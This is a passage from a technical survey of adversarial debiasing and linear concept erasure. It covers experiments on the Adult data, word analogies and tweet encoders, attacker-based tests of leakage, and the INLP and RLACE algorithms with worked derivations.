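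Celis and Keswani tested the conflict by altering the income labels in the Adult census data to raise the correlation between income and gender from its natural 0.21. On the three most correlated versions, an existing implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method predicted a low income for everyone, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly but is useless. In Celis and Keswani's own variant of the method, keeping the projection always gave more equal rates of positive predictions than dropping it. They also prove a convergence theorem, but in their formulation the model and the fairness classifier both try to increase the same function, so the theorem does not show that two opposed players converge.

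### The toy experiment, and what stays in the hidden layers

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. A fair coin sets the protected attribute r to 0 or 1. A hidden quantity v is normally distributed around r with variance 1, and u and w are separate measurements of v, each with noise of variance 1. The model receives r and u and must predict whether w is positive.

An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the logistic function, so r = 1 raises the score directly. Deleting r from the inputs would not equalize scores between the groups, because u is also higher on average when r = 1. With an attribute classifier enforcing demographic parity, the model learned roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). This score depends only on u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups.

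With a cutoff of one half, the model with these weights predicts a positive outcome for 76% of each group, although the true rates are 50% for r = 0 and 76% for r = 1. The model achieves parity by using r to cancel u's dependence on r, so two people with the same u get different scores if they belong to different groups.

The hidden layers may therefore still encode Z, and fair predictions are not evidence that they don't. For example, if a network's last hidden layer holds u and r, followed by the weights above, its output is independent of r, but a new classifier trained on that layer can recover r perfectly. The method protects Ŷ for one task but offers no protection when someone reuses the hidden vectors for another.

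### Word analogies

The second experiment used word embeddings, vectors that represent words, trained on Wikipedia to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to what?". The usual answer is the word nearest to v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the vectors of the three given words. The model outputs v − wwᵀv, and its only parameter is the vector w. If w has length one, this removes the component of v along w. Zhang and colleagues computed a gender direction from ten pairs of male and female words, and the attribute classifier was trained to predict how far the correct answer's vector lies along that direction.

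Without debiasing, w had length 0.82 and was nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, with an inner product of 0.08. Debiasing raised the length to 0.96 and the inner product to 0.55. For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", the top completions changed from nurse, nanny, fiancée and maid to nurse, obstetrician, pediatrician and dentist. Nurse stayed first because it is the nearest neighbour of doctor in these embeddings.

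This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it consists of example analogies with no count over a test set. The removal is also partial. If the gender direction has length one, w lies about 55 degrees away from it, and a vector pointing exactly along the gender direction would keep 70% of its gender component.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, adapted the experiment so that training changes the embeddings themselves, and so tested hidden vectors rather than outputs. The corpus was Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with only 1,312 distinct words. Kenna took the 200 words leaning most towards "he" and the 200 leaning most towards "she", and checked how well a clustering algorithm could separate the two groups. It sorted 99.4% correctly before debiasing, 88.9% after a linear projection that removes the he–she direction, and 66% after adversarial training,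 where 50% would mean complete mixing. Kenna did not test whether the adversarially trained vectors still represent meaning well, so part of the mixing could come from general damage to the vectors.

### Error rates on the Adult data

The main test of equalized odds was the Adult income task, with logistic regression as the model. The attribute classifier received Y and the model's output, rescaled by multiplying its log-odds by a learnable factor. A large factor turns a probability into nearly a yes-or-no decision, so the classifier could use the model's decisions as well as its scores.

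Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues publish the error rates and the counts behind them, from which the last two rows of this table follow:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
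| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8 points to 1, and neither remaining difference in error rates is statistically significant. Almost all of this reduction came from the model correctly identifying 222 fewer high-earning men, while it identified only two more high-earning women. False positives among women rose from 120 to 313, so accuracy fell by 3.5 points for women, compared with half a point for men. Men are still almost twice as likely as women to get a positive prediction, which equalized odds permits because 30% of the men in the test data are high earners and only 11% of the women are.

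At first, training often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, but raising α over time helped. Zhang and colleagues warn that the algorithm quickly diverges with the wrong settings.

### Replications without the projection

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied a simplified version to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending, with race as Z. They dropped the projection and trained the model on its task loss minus the attribute classifier's loss. The gap between Black and white defendants fell from 21 points to 2 in the share labelled high-risk, from 27 to 2 in false negatives, and from 15 to 1 in false positives. AUC, the probability that the model scores a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The commercial COMPAS score had an AUC of 0.66 on the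 same people. It was slightly better calibrated by race than the adversarially trained model, meaning that a given score corresponded to more similar reoffending rates in the two groups.

So the projection is not always necessary. Wadsworth and colleagues also tried connecting the attribute classifier to a hidden layer, but training became less stable and needed more tuning, and fairness did not improve. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) omits the projection too, and applies the adversarial training to a separate model that adjusts the predictions of an already trained one. This suits organisations that cannot retrain the original model.

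### Conditioning on the label

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that independence is the wrong target when Y and Z are correlated only because of how the data were collected. Suppose a training set contains mostly light-furred dogs and dark-furred cats, while fur colour and species are unrelated in the images the classifier will be used on later. A perfect classifier ignores fur colour, but its output on the training set still correlates with fur colour because the correct labels do, so a penalty on that correlation would increase the perfect classifier's loss.

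They prove this for linear data. Let the signal S determine the label, Y = ζS, and let the unwanted attribute be Z = aS + bE, where E is noise independent of S. The optimal classifier recovers S and outputs ζS. The covariance of this output with Z is ζa·Var(S), which is nonzero whenever the training data are biased, so the output is not independent of Z. Given Y, however, the output is constant and therefore conditionally independent of Z.

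In a synthetic test, every training image of a cross was green and every square violet, with some noise in the colour, while shape and colour were unrelated in the test images. A network trained to recognise shape without debiasing reached 81.9% accuracy. Three versions of the conditional penalty raised this to between 84.0% and 85.4%. Both of Zhang and colleagues' versions lowered it, to 73.6% with the output alone and 74.7% with the true label added. On photographs of cats and dogs, one conditional penalty gave the best accuracy in seven of eight biased training sets, but it beat no debiasing by at most 1.8 points, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

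Reimers and colleagues describe their work as the first to use conditional independence in adversarial debiasing. This claim is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues' equalized-odds version already aims at the same condition, and its poor result suggests that conditioning alone is not enough. A more convincing comparison keeps the rest of the method fixed and switches one kernel-based measure of dependence from its unconditional to its conditional form, which raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6% for recognising shape and from 59.0% to 86.8% for recognising colour.

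The argument also assumes that Z has no real effect on Y. Reimers and colleagues give workplace absence as a case where this assumption fails, because pregnancy links sex to the label itself.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two targets at the level of representations, using invertible networks instead of an attribute classifier. In one test on the Adult dataset, they removed half of the high earners from the group that had fewer of them. Making the representation independent of the attribute cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. Making it independent given the label cut the equalized-odds gap to 0.08 and lowered AUC only to 0.86. Parikh and colleagues point out that both conditions are stricter than fair decisions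 require, since decisions at one cutoff can be equal across groups even when the representations differ. This supports working on outputs when only the decisions matter.

### Benchmarks

Adversarial debiasing is now a standard baseline. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes an implementation. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, lists this implementation as suitable for binary classification on tabular data.

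Adversarial debiasing gives good results on average, but they vary by task. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods 20 times on each of 32 tasks. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's average true positive rate from 70.4% to 65.4% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 60.5% to 64.9%. The disadvantaged group's average gain is larger than its gain on Zhang and colleagues' Adult test. That group's rate rose significantly in 16 tasks, fell in 4 and did not change significantly in 12.

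Adversarial debiasing also performed unevenly in other benchmarks. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, compared seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but its rank varied widely between datasets, and gains in fairness often came with sharp losses in performance. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments and found that users can generally control the trade-off between fairness and performance with a single setting. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, even with gradient reversal to stabilise it.

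*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applies adversarial debiasing to models that predict whether students will answer correctly. It measures bias by the area between the performance curves of two groups of students. In all but one configuration, debiasing changed this area by at most 0.0015, less than the variation between training runs. In the remaining configuration, the bias almost disappeared, but AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

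## Why a failing classifier does not show that the information is gone

The attribute classifier's accuracy can fall to the level of guessing during adversarial training even though the representations still contain information about Z. Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers to predict Z from the finished representations, and these recovered much of what the original classifier had missed.

### Hiding the author of a tweet

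The encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs its final state as X. The task classifier and the attribute classifier each have one hidden layer, and the encoder trains by gradient reversal. In the sentiment task, the network predicts whether an emoji deleted from the tweet was positive or negative. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet originally mentioned another user.

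The race labels come from a model that used tweet authors' locations and words to sort tweets into two dialects. Elazar and Goldberg treat these dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. The gender and age labels come from 436 users whom annotators looked up individually. Each dataset has at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets. Both Y and Z are balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

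After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the attribute classifier, on the same training tweets. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the attribute classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.0% on the development tweets, but the attacker reached 56.0%. That gap is much larger than the sampling error, which is about one point either way on 10,000 tweets. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%.

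The other pairs of task and attribute show the same pattern. The last column gives the share of the accuracy above 50% that adversarial training removed:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
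| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

The attribute classifier's accuracy ended within about one point of 50% in three of these pairs and within four points for mention and race. It therefore did not show how much of the leakage training had removed, which was over half in one case and less than a quarter in two others.

An accuracy of 56% applies to a single tweet, and an attacker who has many vectors from one person can combine them to do better. If the attacker's errors were independent across tweets, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same person would be right about 89% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

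### Overfitting, rare words and the recurrent layer

Overfitting does not explain why attackers can still recover the hidden attributes. If the encoder had learned to hide attributes such as race only in the tweets it trained on, attackers trained and tested on those tweets would do no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task.

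They also suspected that the vectors of rare words might keep an association with one group, because a word that appears only a few times in training gets few updates. To check, they repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and collected the tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. The words in these tweets, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", were significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly.

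Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the leakage came from the word vectors or the recurrent layer by swapping these parts between two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five attribute classifiers. An attacker scored 64.5% on the unprotected encoder and 54.8% on the protected one. The score was 59.3% with unprotected word vectors and a protected recurrent layer, and 67.8% with protected word vectors and an unprotected recurrent layer. Most of the leakage therefore came from the recurrent layer, and rare words can explain only a small part of it.

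### How information gets past the classifier

The attacker had the same architecture as the attribute classifier, so it succeeded because the representation had stopped changing, not because it was larger. During training, the encoder only has to make the current classifier fail, and it can do so by moving information about Z somewhere that classifier gives no weight.

Suppose X has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder stores gender in x₁, as 1 for women and −1 for men. The attribute classifier has learned the score 2x₁, so it is always right and its cross-entropy is 0.13. The encoder then moves gender to x₂ and sets x₁ to zero. The classifier gives everyone a score of zero and a probability of one half, and its loss rises to 0.693. Deleting gender would have produced the same loss, but here a new classifier can predict gender perfectly from x₂.

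In the example, H(Z | X) is zero before and after the move, so the whole increase in the loss comes from the KL term, which measures the classifier's own error. The encoder's objective weights both terms equally, so it does not favour deleting information over moving it.

With more training, the classifier in the example would learn to use x₂, but the encoder could then move the gender information again. Such games can keep cycling, so the final representation depends on when training stops.

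*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a failure that does not depend on the encoder and classifier adapting to each other. In its example, one fixed feature represents profession and another represents gender, and a trainable layer combines them into a single number. Two different combinations allow a classifier to predict profession with 100% accuracy while a gender classifier stays at 50%. One ignores gender, but training leads to the other, which includes some gender, because it separates the professions by a wider margin. The final profession classifier therefore uses gender even though the gender classifier does no better than chance.

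The proof covers linear classifiers on frozen features, so it does not show that every adversarially trained network behaves this way. In the experiments, though, the representation usually retained about as much of the unwanted feature after adversarial training as after ordinary training.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversarial training by enlarging the attribute classifier's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising λ from 1 to as much as 5, and training the encoder against several classifiers with different random starting weights. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, and its middle two columns use the best setting they found for each attribute.

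| Attribute (task) | Standard | Larger classifier | Larger λ | Five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment) | 56.0% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Gender (mention) | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Age (mention) | 57.3% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 55.7% |

These are the best results, chosen after the fact, and neighbouring settings could be much worse. A hidden layer of 500 units lowered the attacker's accuracy on age to 54.3%, but one of 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, slightly above its accuracy with no adversarial training. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy.

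An ensemble of five attribute classifiers gave the most consistent improvement, but the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing for the first five epochs (passes through the data). With ten, the model could not learn the main task at all. Adding classifiers has some of the same effect as raising λ, because the ensemble adds up the reversed gradients of all its members. Restarting the attribute classifier periodically, giving it more layers and combining the remedies did not help further.

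Different starting weights do not guarantee that the classifiers learn different things. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty for overlap between their hidden layers:

$$\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert H_i^{\top}H_j\rVert_F^2$$

Here H_i contains the hidden-layer outputs of classifier i, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the product's squared entries. The penalty is zero when the hidden features of different classifiers are orthogonal. The encoder then has to hide Z from classifiers that detect it in different ways. The method also averages the classifiers' losses instead of adding them, so a larger ensemble does not automatically have a stronger effect on the encoder.

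They used tweets again, with sentiment as the task and race as the attribute. The training data had an 80/20 imbalance of race within each sentiment, and the test data were balanced. The encoder was DeepMoji, frozen, followed by two trainable layers. These are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Task accuracy | TPR gap | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
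| One classifier | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary classifiers | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse classifiers | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diversity made the predictions fairer and the results more stable between runs. It barely changed the hidden layer, from which a linear attacker still identified race about 84% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested offers meaningful privacy, which they attribute partly to the frozen encoder. They also tested INLP, which repeatedly finds linear directions that predict Z and projects them out. INLP cut the attacker's accuracy on the hidden layer to 66.6% but left a TPR gap of 25.1 points, so improving one measure does not reliably improve the other.

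### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The problem is not limited to LSTMs or tweets. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six adversarial methods meant to hide gender and identity in motion-sensor recordings from 24 people while keeping activities such as walking recognisable. On their normalised score, 0% means no better than always guessing the most common class, and 100% means as accurate as a classifier trained on the original recordings.

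On gender, the classifiers trained alongside the six methods scored between 0% and 18%, while new attackers scored between 56% and 66%. For one method, GAP, the score rose from 0% to 64%. On identity, scores rose from at most 7% to between 31% and 50%. Anything worse than guessing scores zero, so some of the original zeros may come from classifiers that were systematically wrong.

Chen and colleagues were arguing for their own alternative, which replaces each recording with another chosen at random according to learned probabilities. New attackers scored 0% on gender and identity against this method. But the weakness Chen and colleagues found in the adversarial methods agrees with the earlier results on tweets.

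In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity while hiding its sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source study. To make the attribute classifier a strong opponent, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The classifier's loss rose and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that the encoder was suppressing the attributes.

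A logistic regression trained on the finished representation still recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes. Logistic regression is much simpler than the multi-layer network it outperformed, so even a large, frequently updated classifier can miss information that is linearly available. The logistic regression's accuracy mostly fell as the weight of the adversarial term increased, though not at every step.

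Paul and colleagues suggest that the attributes may survive because they are correlated with age, or because the adversary had limited capacity. Correlation could explain why removing the attributes completely would hurt the age predictions, but not why a simple model could detect attributes that the larger one did not. Limited capacity also seems unlikely to explain this.

Adversarial training can also make leakage worse. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained encoders to transmit face photographs over a noisy channel so that the receiver could tell whether the person was smiling. Gradient reversal raised the accuracy with which new attackers predicted gender from the received vectors to 70.6%, from 56.9% with no privacy protection. With Roy and Boddeti's entropy method, accuracy was 57.0%, about the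 same as with no protection.

Eid and colleagues do not explain the increase. The encoder may have learned to make its classifier predict the wrong gender, which requires encoding gender clearly. In a speech test with ten groups of similar-sounding speakers, gradient reversal also raised the attackers' accuracy, from 23.3% to 28.3%.

### Evidence that leakage falls

New attackers often recover less after adversarial training, as they did in all four of Elazar and Goldberg's original tests. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the mention experiments on a test set whose authors did not appear in the training data. Attackers' accuracy fell from 67.9% to 53.5% on age and from 56.8% to 53.7% on gender. For age, leakage fell by about 80%, compared with 22% in the original experiment.

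Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Most scored close to 50%, including those trained on the encoder that had no adversary. The researchers conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample of tweets, and that the reported leakage would not bias the model's decisions on new data. One exception was age in blogs, where accuracy was higher with adversarial training (55.1%) than without it (50.6%).

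An attacker trained on tweets failing on blogs is a good reason to distrust a leakage figure from a single dataset, but it doesn't show that the representations are safe. The attacker may fail because gender shows up differently in blogs. Someone with labelled blogs could train a new attacker on them, which Barrett and colleagues did not try. They also left out race, where the original leakage was largest and the attacker did better on unseen tweets than on the development set.

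### How to test a representation

Training new attackers can reveal leakage but cannot prove its absence. The experiments above suggest how to make the test hard to pass by accident:

1. Finish training the eraser, freeze it, and train every attacker from scratch. The accuracy of the classifier used during training does not count as a test result.
2. Use separate data to train the eraser, train the attackers, choose their settings and measure their accuracy. No person should appear in more than one of these sets, because an attacker could otherwise recognise individuals. Eid and colleagues chose the learning rate of their strongest attacker by its accuracy on its own training data, and acknowledge that it could overfit as a result.
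3. Try several families of attacker, including a linear one and neural networks of different sizes, with several learning rates and random seeds. The mouse study shows why simple attackers belong in the test, and the four-cluster example shows why they are not enough. *FairNVT* (2026), on image classifiers, reports that attackers with extra hidden layers recovered more of the sensitive attribute. Choose the strongest attacker on the validation data and report its accuracy on the test data; an average over attackers hides the one that succeeded.
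4. Balance Z within each value of Y when training and testing the attackers. If men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones, an attacker could predict gender with 80% accuracy just by recognising sentiment. Where balancing is impossible, report the accuracy of an attacker that sees only Y. In the photograph experiment this was 58.0%, so the 56.9% for the unprotected system is no evidence of leakage beyond the task label, whereas 70.6% is.
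5. Run the same attackers on the original representation, to show how much there was to remove, and on randomly shuffled labels, to show what guessing looks like on that dataset.
6. Repeat the test on a new sample, once with the old attackers and once with attackers retrained on the new data. The old attackers show whether the same pattern carries over, and the retrained ones show whether Z is still available to someone with labels from the new population.

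## RLACE: removing a subspace by a linear game

A deep encoder can defeat its attribute classifier by encoding gender in a part of the representation to which the classifier gives no weight. If both players are limited to linear operations, the game becomes simple enough to analyse, and for some losses the eraser's best move has an exact formula. Ravfogel and colleagues study a game in which the eraser is given a fixed set of vectors and can only delete directions from them, while the attribute classifier can only compute weighted sums. Their algorithm, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), grew out of INLP, an earlier method that involves no game.

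### Iterative nullspace projection

Shauli Ravfogel, Yanai Elazar and three co-authors introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). A linear classifier with weights w gives each vector x the score wᵀx, and the vectors with a score of zero make up its nullspace. If every x moves to the nearest point of the nullspace, the classifier has nothing left to use. INLP repeats this step:

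1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the current vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Multiply every vector by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. This deletes the direction w and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no new classifier does better than guessing.

*Null It Out* uses the orthogonal projection because it changes the distances between vectors less than any other projection onto the same nullspace. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each predict part of the attribute. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension. The final eraser is the product of the matrices from all rounds.

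For example, suppose women's biographies are at (2, 1) and (0, −1), men's are at (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and the four clusters are equally common. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right. Deleting that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, which is 1.5 or −0.5 for women and 0.5 or −1.5 for men. A new classifier that predicts "woman" when the average is above 1 is still right for three of the four clusters. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and, with it, everything else the vectors contained.

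Deleting x₁ alone would have been enough to remove the gender information. The other coordinate, x₂, is 1 for half of each gender and −1 for the other half, so it is independent of gender. The trained classifier gives x₂ weight only because x₂ cancels the noise in x₁. Deleting the classifier's direction removes the cleaned-up gender signal but leaves part of the noisy signal from x₁.

Ravfogel explained in a LessWrong comment that the RLACE paper began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. The direction that encodes a concept most clearly is not necessarily the one whose deletion removes it. A linear classifier keeps its full accuracy if we delete everything except its own direction w, since w is all it uses. But if we delete w instead, a new classifier may still be able to predict the concept from the rest of the space.

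### The game

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of N vectors and one column for each of their D dimensions, and let z list the N values of the attribute. Assume that X and z are centred, so that every column has mean zero. The eraser chooses K directions and deletes them with an orthogonal projection:

$$P = I - W^{\top}W, \qquad WW^{\top} = I_K$$

The rows of W are K perpendicular vectors of length one, and these are the directions that P deletes. P therefore keeps D − K dimensions. The eraser moves first, and the classifier answers with its best weights θ:

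$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(z_n,\; g(\theta^{\top}P x_n)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and g turns a score into a prediction. In linear regression g leaves the score unchanged, and in logistic regression it converts the score into a probability.

RLACE is the guardedness game with the eraser limited to projections. The game does not use the task label Y, so other information is protected only by the limit K on how many dimensions the eraser may delete. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smallest K that brings the loss to its maximum.

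Ravfogel and colleagues first published the game in the min–max order, with the classifier moving first, and later corrected it. The order matters because a classifier that moves first can choose θ = 0, which gives the same loss under every projection, so the solution would not identify which directions to delete.

### Linear regression

When the loss is squared error, the eraser needs to delete only one direction, v = Xᵀz (Xᵀy in the paper's notation):

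$$P^{*} = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}, \qquad v = X^{\top}z$$

Each entry of v is N times the covariance between one coordinate of the representation and the attribute. We prove that P\* is optimal by bounding the value of the game from both sides.

The upper bound of ‖z‖² holds for every projection because the classifier can always set θ = 0, which predicts zero for every example and gives that loss.

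For the lower bound, suppose the eraser deletes v, so that vᵀP\* = 0. For any weights θ, the loss is then

$$\lVert z - XP^{*}\theta\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2v^{\top}P^{*}\theta + \lVert XP^{*}\theta\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert XP^{*}\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, so no classifier has a loss below ‖z‖². The two bounds agree, so the value of the game is ‖z‖², or N times the variance of the attribute. This is the loss from always predicting the mean, so deleting more dimensions cannot raise it.

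INLP generally deletes a different direction. The best regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, and the inverse matrix usually turns them away from Xᵀz. If we score women as 1 and men as −1 in the example above, then

$$X^{\top}z = \begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}z=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The game's solution deletes x₁, while INLP deletes x₁ − x₂. INLP will eventually make the regression useless, but it may delete more dimensions than necessary.

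For a binary attribute, Xᵀz points along the line between the two groups' mean vectors, so removing that direction makes the means equal. Equal means are the condition for linear guardedness, so removing this one direction also solves the logistic regression game, at least on the data used to compute it. Ravfogel and colleagues report no closed form for logistic regression and search for the direction numerically.

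*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses mean projection, which deletes the difference in means directly. It compares one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Both methods hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well, but mean projection changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on a test of gender stereotypes. However, most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, so the researchers doubted that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

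### Partial least squares

Partial least squares looks for the direction along which the vectors covary most with the attribute. Unlike regression, it does not use one coordinate to cancel the noise in another. The classifier picks a θ of length one to maximize (zᵀXθ)², which equals θᵀAθ with A = XᵀzzᵀX. Since the classifier now maximizes a score instead of minimizing a loss, the eraser minimizes it:

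$$\min_{P}\;\max_{\theta}\;\frac{\theta^{\top}PAP\theta}{\lVert P\theta\rVert^2}$$

The solution uses the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches without turning. The stretching factors are the eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. If the eraser deletes nothing, the classifier's best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which scores λ₁. The eraser should delete the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which limits the classifier's score to λ_{K+1}.

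No other choice of K directions does better. Whatever the eraser deletes, it keeps a space of D − K dimensions, and the top K + 1 eigenvectors span a space of K + 1 dimensions. Because these numbers add up to D + 1, one more than the whole space has, the two spaces share at least one direction. Along that direction the score is at least λ_{K+1}, and the classifier is free to choose it. (The paper's printed formula for P subtracts D − K eigenvectors instead of K. This is evidently a slip, because the proof deletes the top K.)

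INLP solves this version exactly. Each round finds and deletes the top remaining eigenvector, so after K rounds it has deleted the same K directions as the optimal eraser. In the four-cluster example, it would delete x₁ in its first round. INLP's failure in regression therefore comes from the direction the classifier picks, not from deleting directions one at a time.

When the attribute is a single number, A has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is again Xᵀz. Deleting more than one direction makes a difference only when the attribute consists of several numbers, as it would if Z had several classes.

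### Logistic regression and the Fantope

Ravfogel and colleagues solve the logistic regression game with gradient steps. This is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set of projections is not convex. In two dimensions, for example, averaging the projection that deletes x₁ with the one that deletes x₂ gives a matrix that halves both coordinates. They therefore let the eraser use any average of projections during training. These averages form the convex hull of the projections, known as the Fantope.

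The paper's notation is confusing here. It gives the matrices in the Fantope a trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of K, but a P that keeps D − K dimensions has a trace of D − K. The definitions fit together if we let M mark what to delete and set P = I − M:

$$\mathcal{F}_K = \{M \text{ symmetric}:\ \text{all eigenvalues between 0 and 1},\ \operatorname{tr}(M)=K\}$$

The eraser deletes a direction completely if its eigenvalue in M is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the eigenvalue is 0. An eigenvalue of 0.7 shrinks the component along that direction to 0.3 of its length.

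In this notation, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Hold M fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the cross-entropy on a small batch of examples.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on M that raises the cross-entropy.
3. Average M with its transpose to keep it symmetric, then replace it with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.
4. After many repetitions, round M to a true projection by setting its K largest eigenvalues to 1 and the others to 0.

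We can work out what the eraser's gradient step does. Let pₙ be the probability of "woman" that the classifier gives to example n, and let zₙ now be 1 for women and 0 for men. The step adds to M a positive multiple of

$$\theta r^{\top} + r\theta^{\top}, \qquad r = \sum_n (z_n - p_n)\,x_n$$

The vector r measures how the representation varies with the classifier's errors. If r points roughly the same way as θ, the classifier is using a direction from which it could still learn more about gender. The step then raises M's eigenvalue along that direction, so the eraser shrinks the representation further along it.

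The projection onto the Fantope uses a formula that Vincent Vu and colleagues developed for a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. It keeps the eigenvectors of M, subtracts the same number γ from every eigenvalue, and clips the results to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda_d^{+} = \min\big(\max(\lambda_d - \gamma,\,0),\,1\big), \qquad \sum_d \lambda_d^{+} = K$$

A larger γ never increases the sum, so the algorithm can find the right value by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Here are two cases with three eigenvalues and K = 1:

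| Eigenvalues after the gradient step | γ | Eigenvalues after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.45 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the top row, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1. Clipping raises the last value to 0, and the sum is 1 as required. The matrix is still a blend of deletions, and the final rounding would turn its eigenvalues into 1, 0 and 0. In the bottom row, the largest eigenvalue exceeds the others by enough that clipping produces a true projection without rounding.

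The rounding is essential because shrinking a direction does not remove its information. If the eraser shrinks a coordinate to 0.3 of its size, a linear classifier can multiply the corresponding weight by about 3.3 and make the same predictions as before. Rounding could change the solution a lot, but it seems to change little in practice. In a run on word vectors with K = 6, six eigenvalues ended close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

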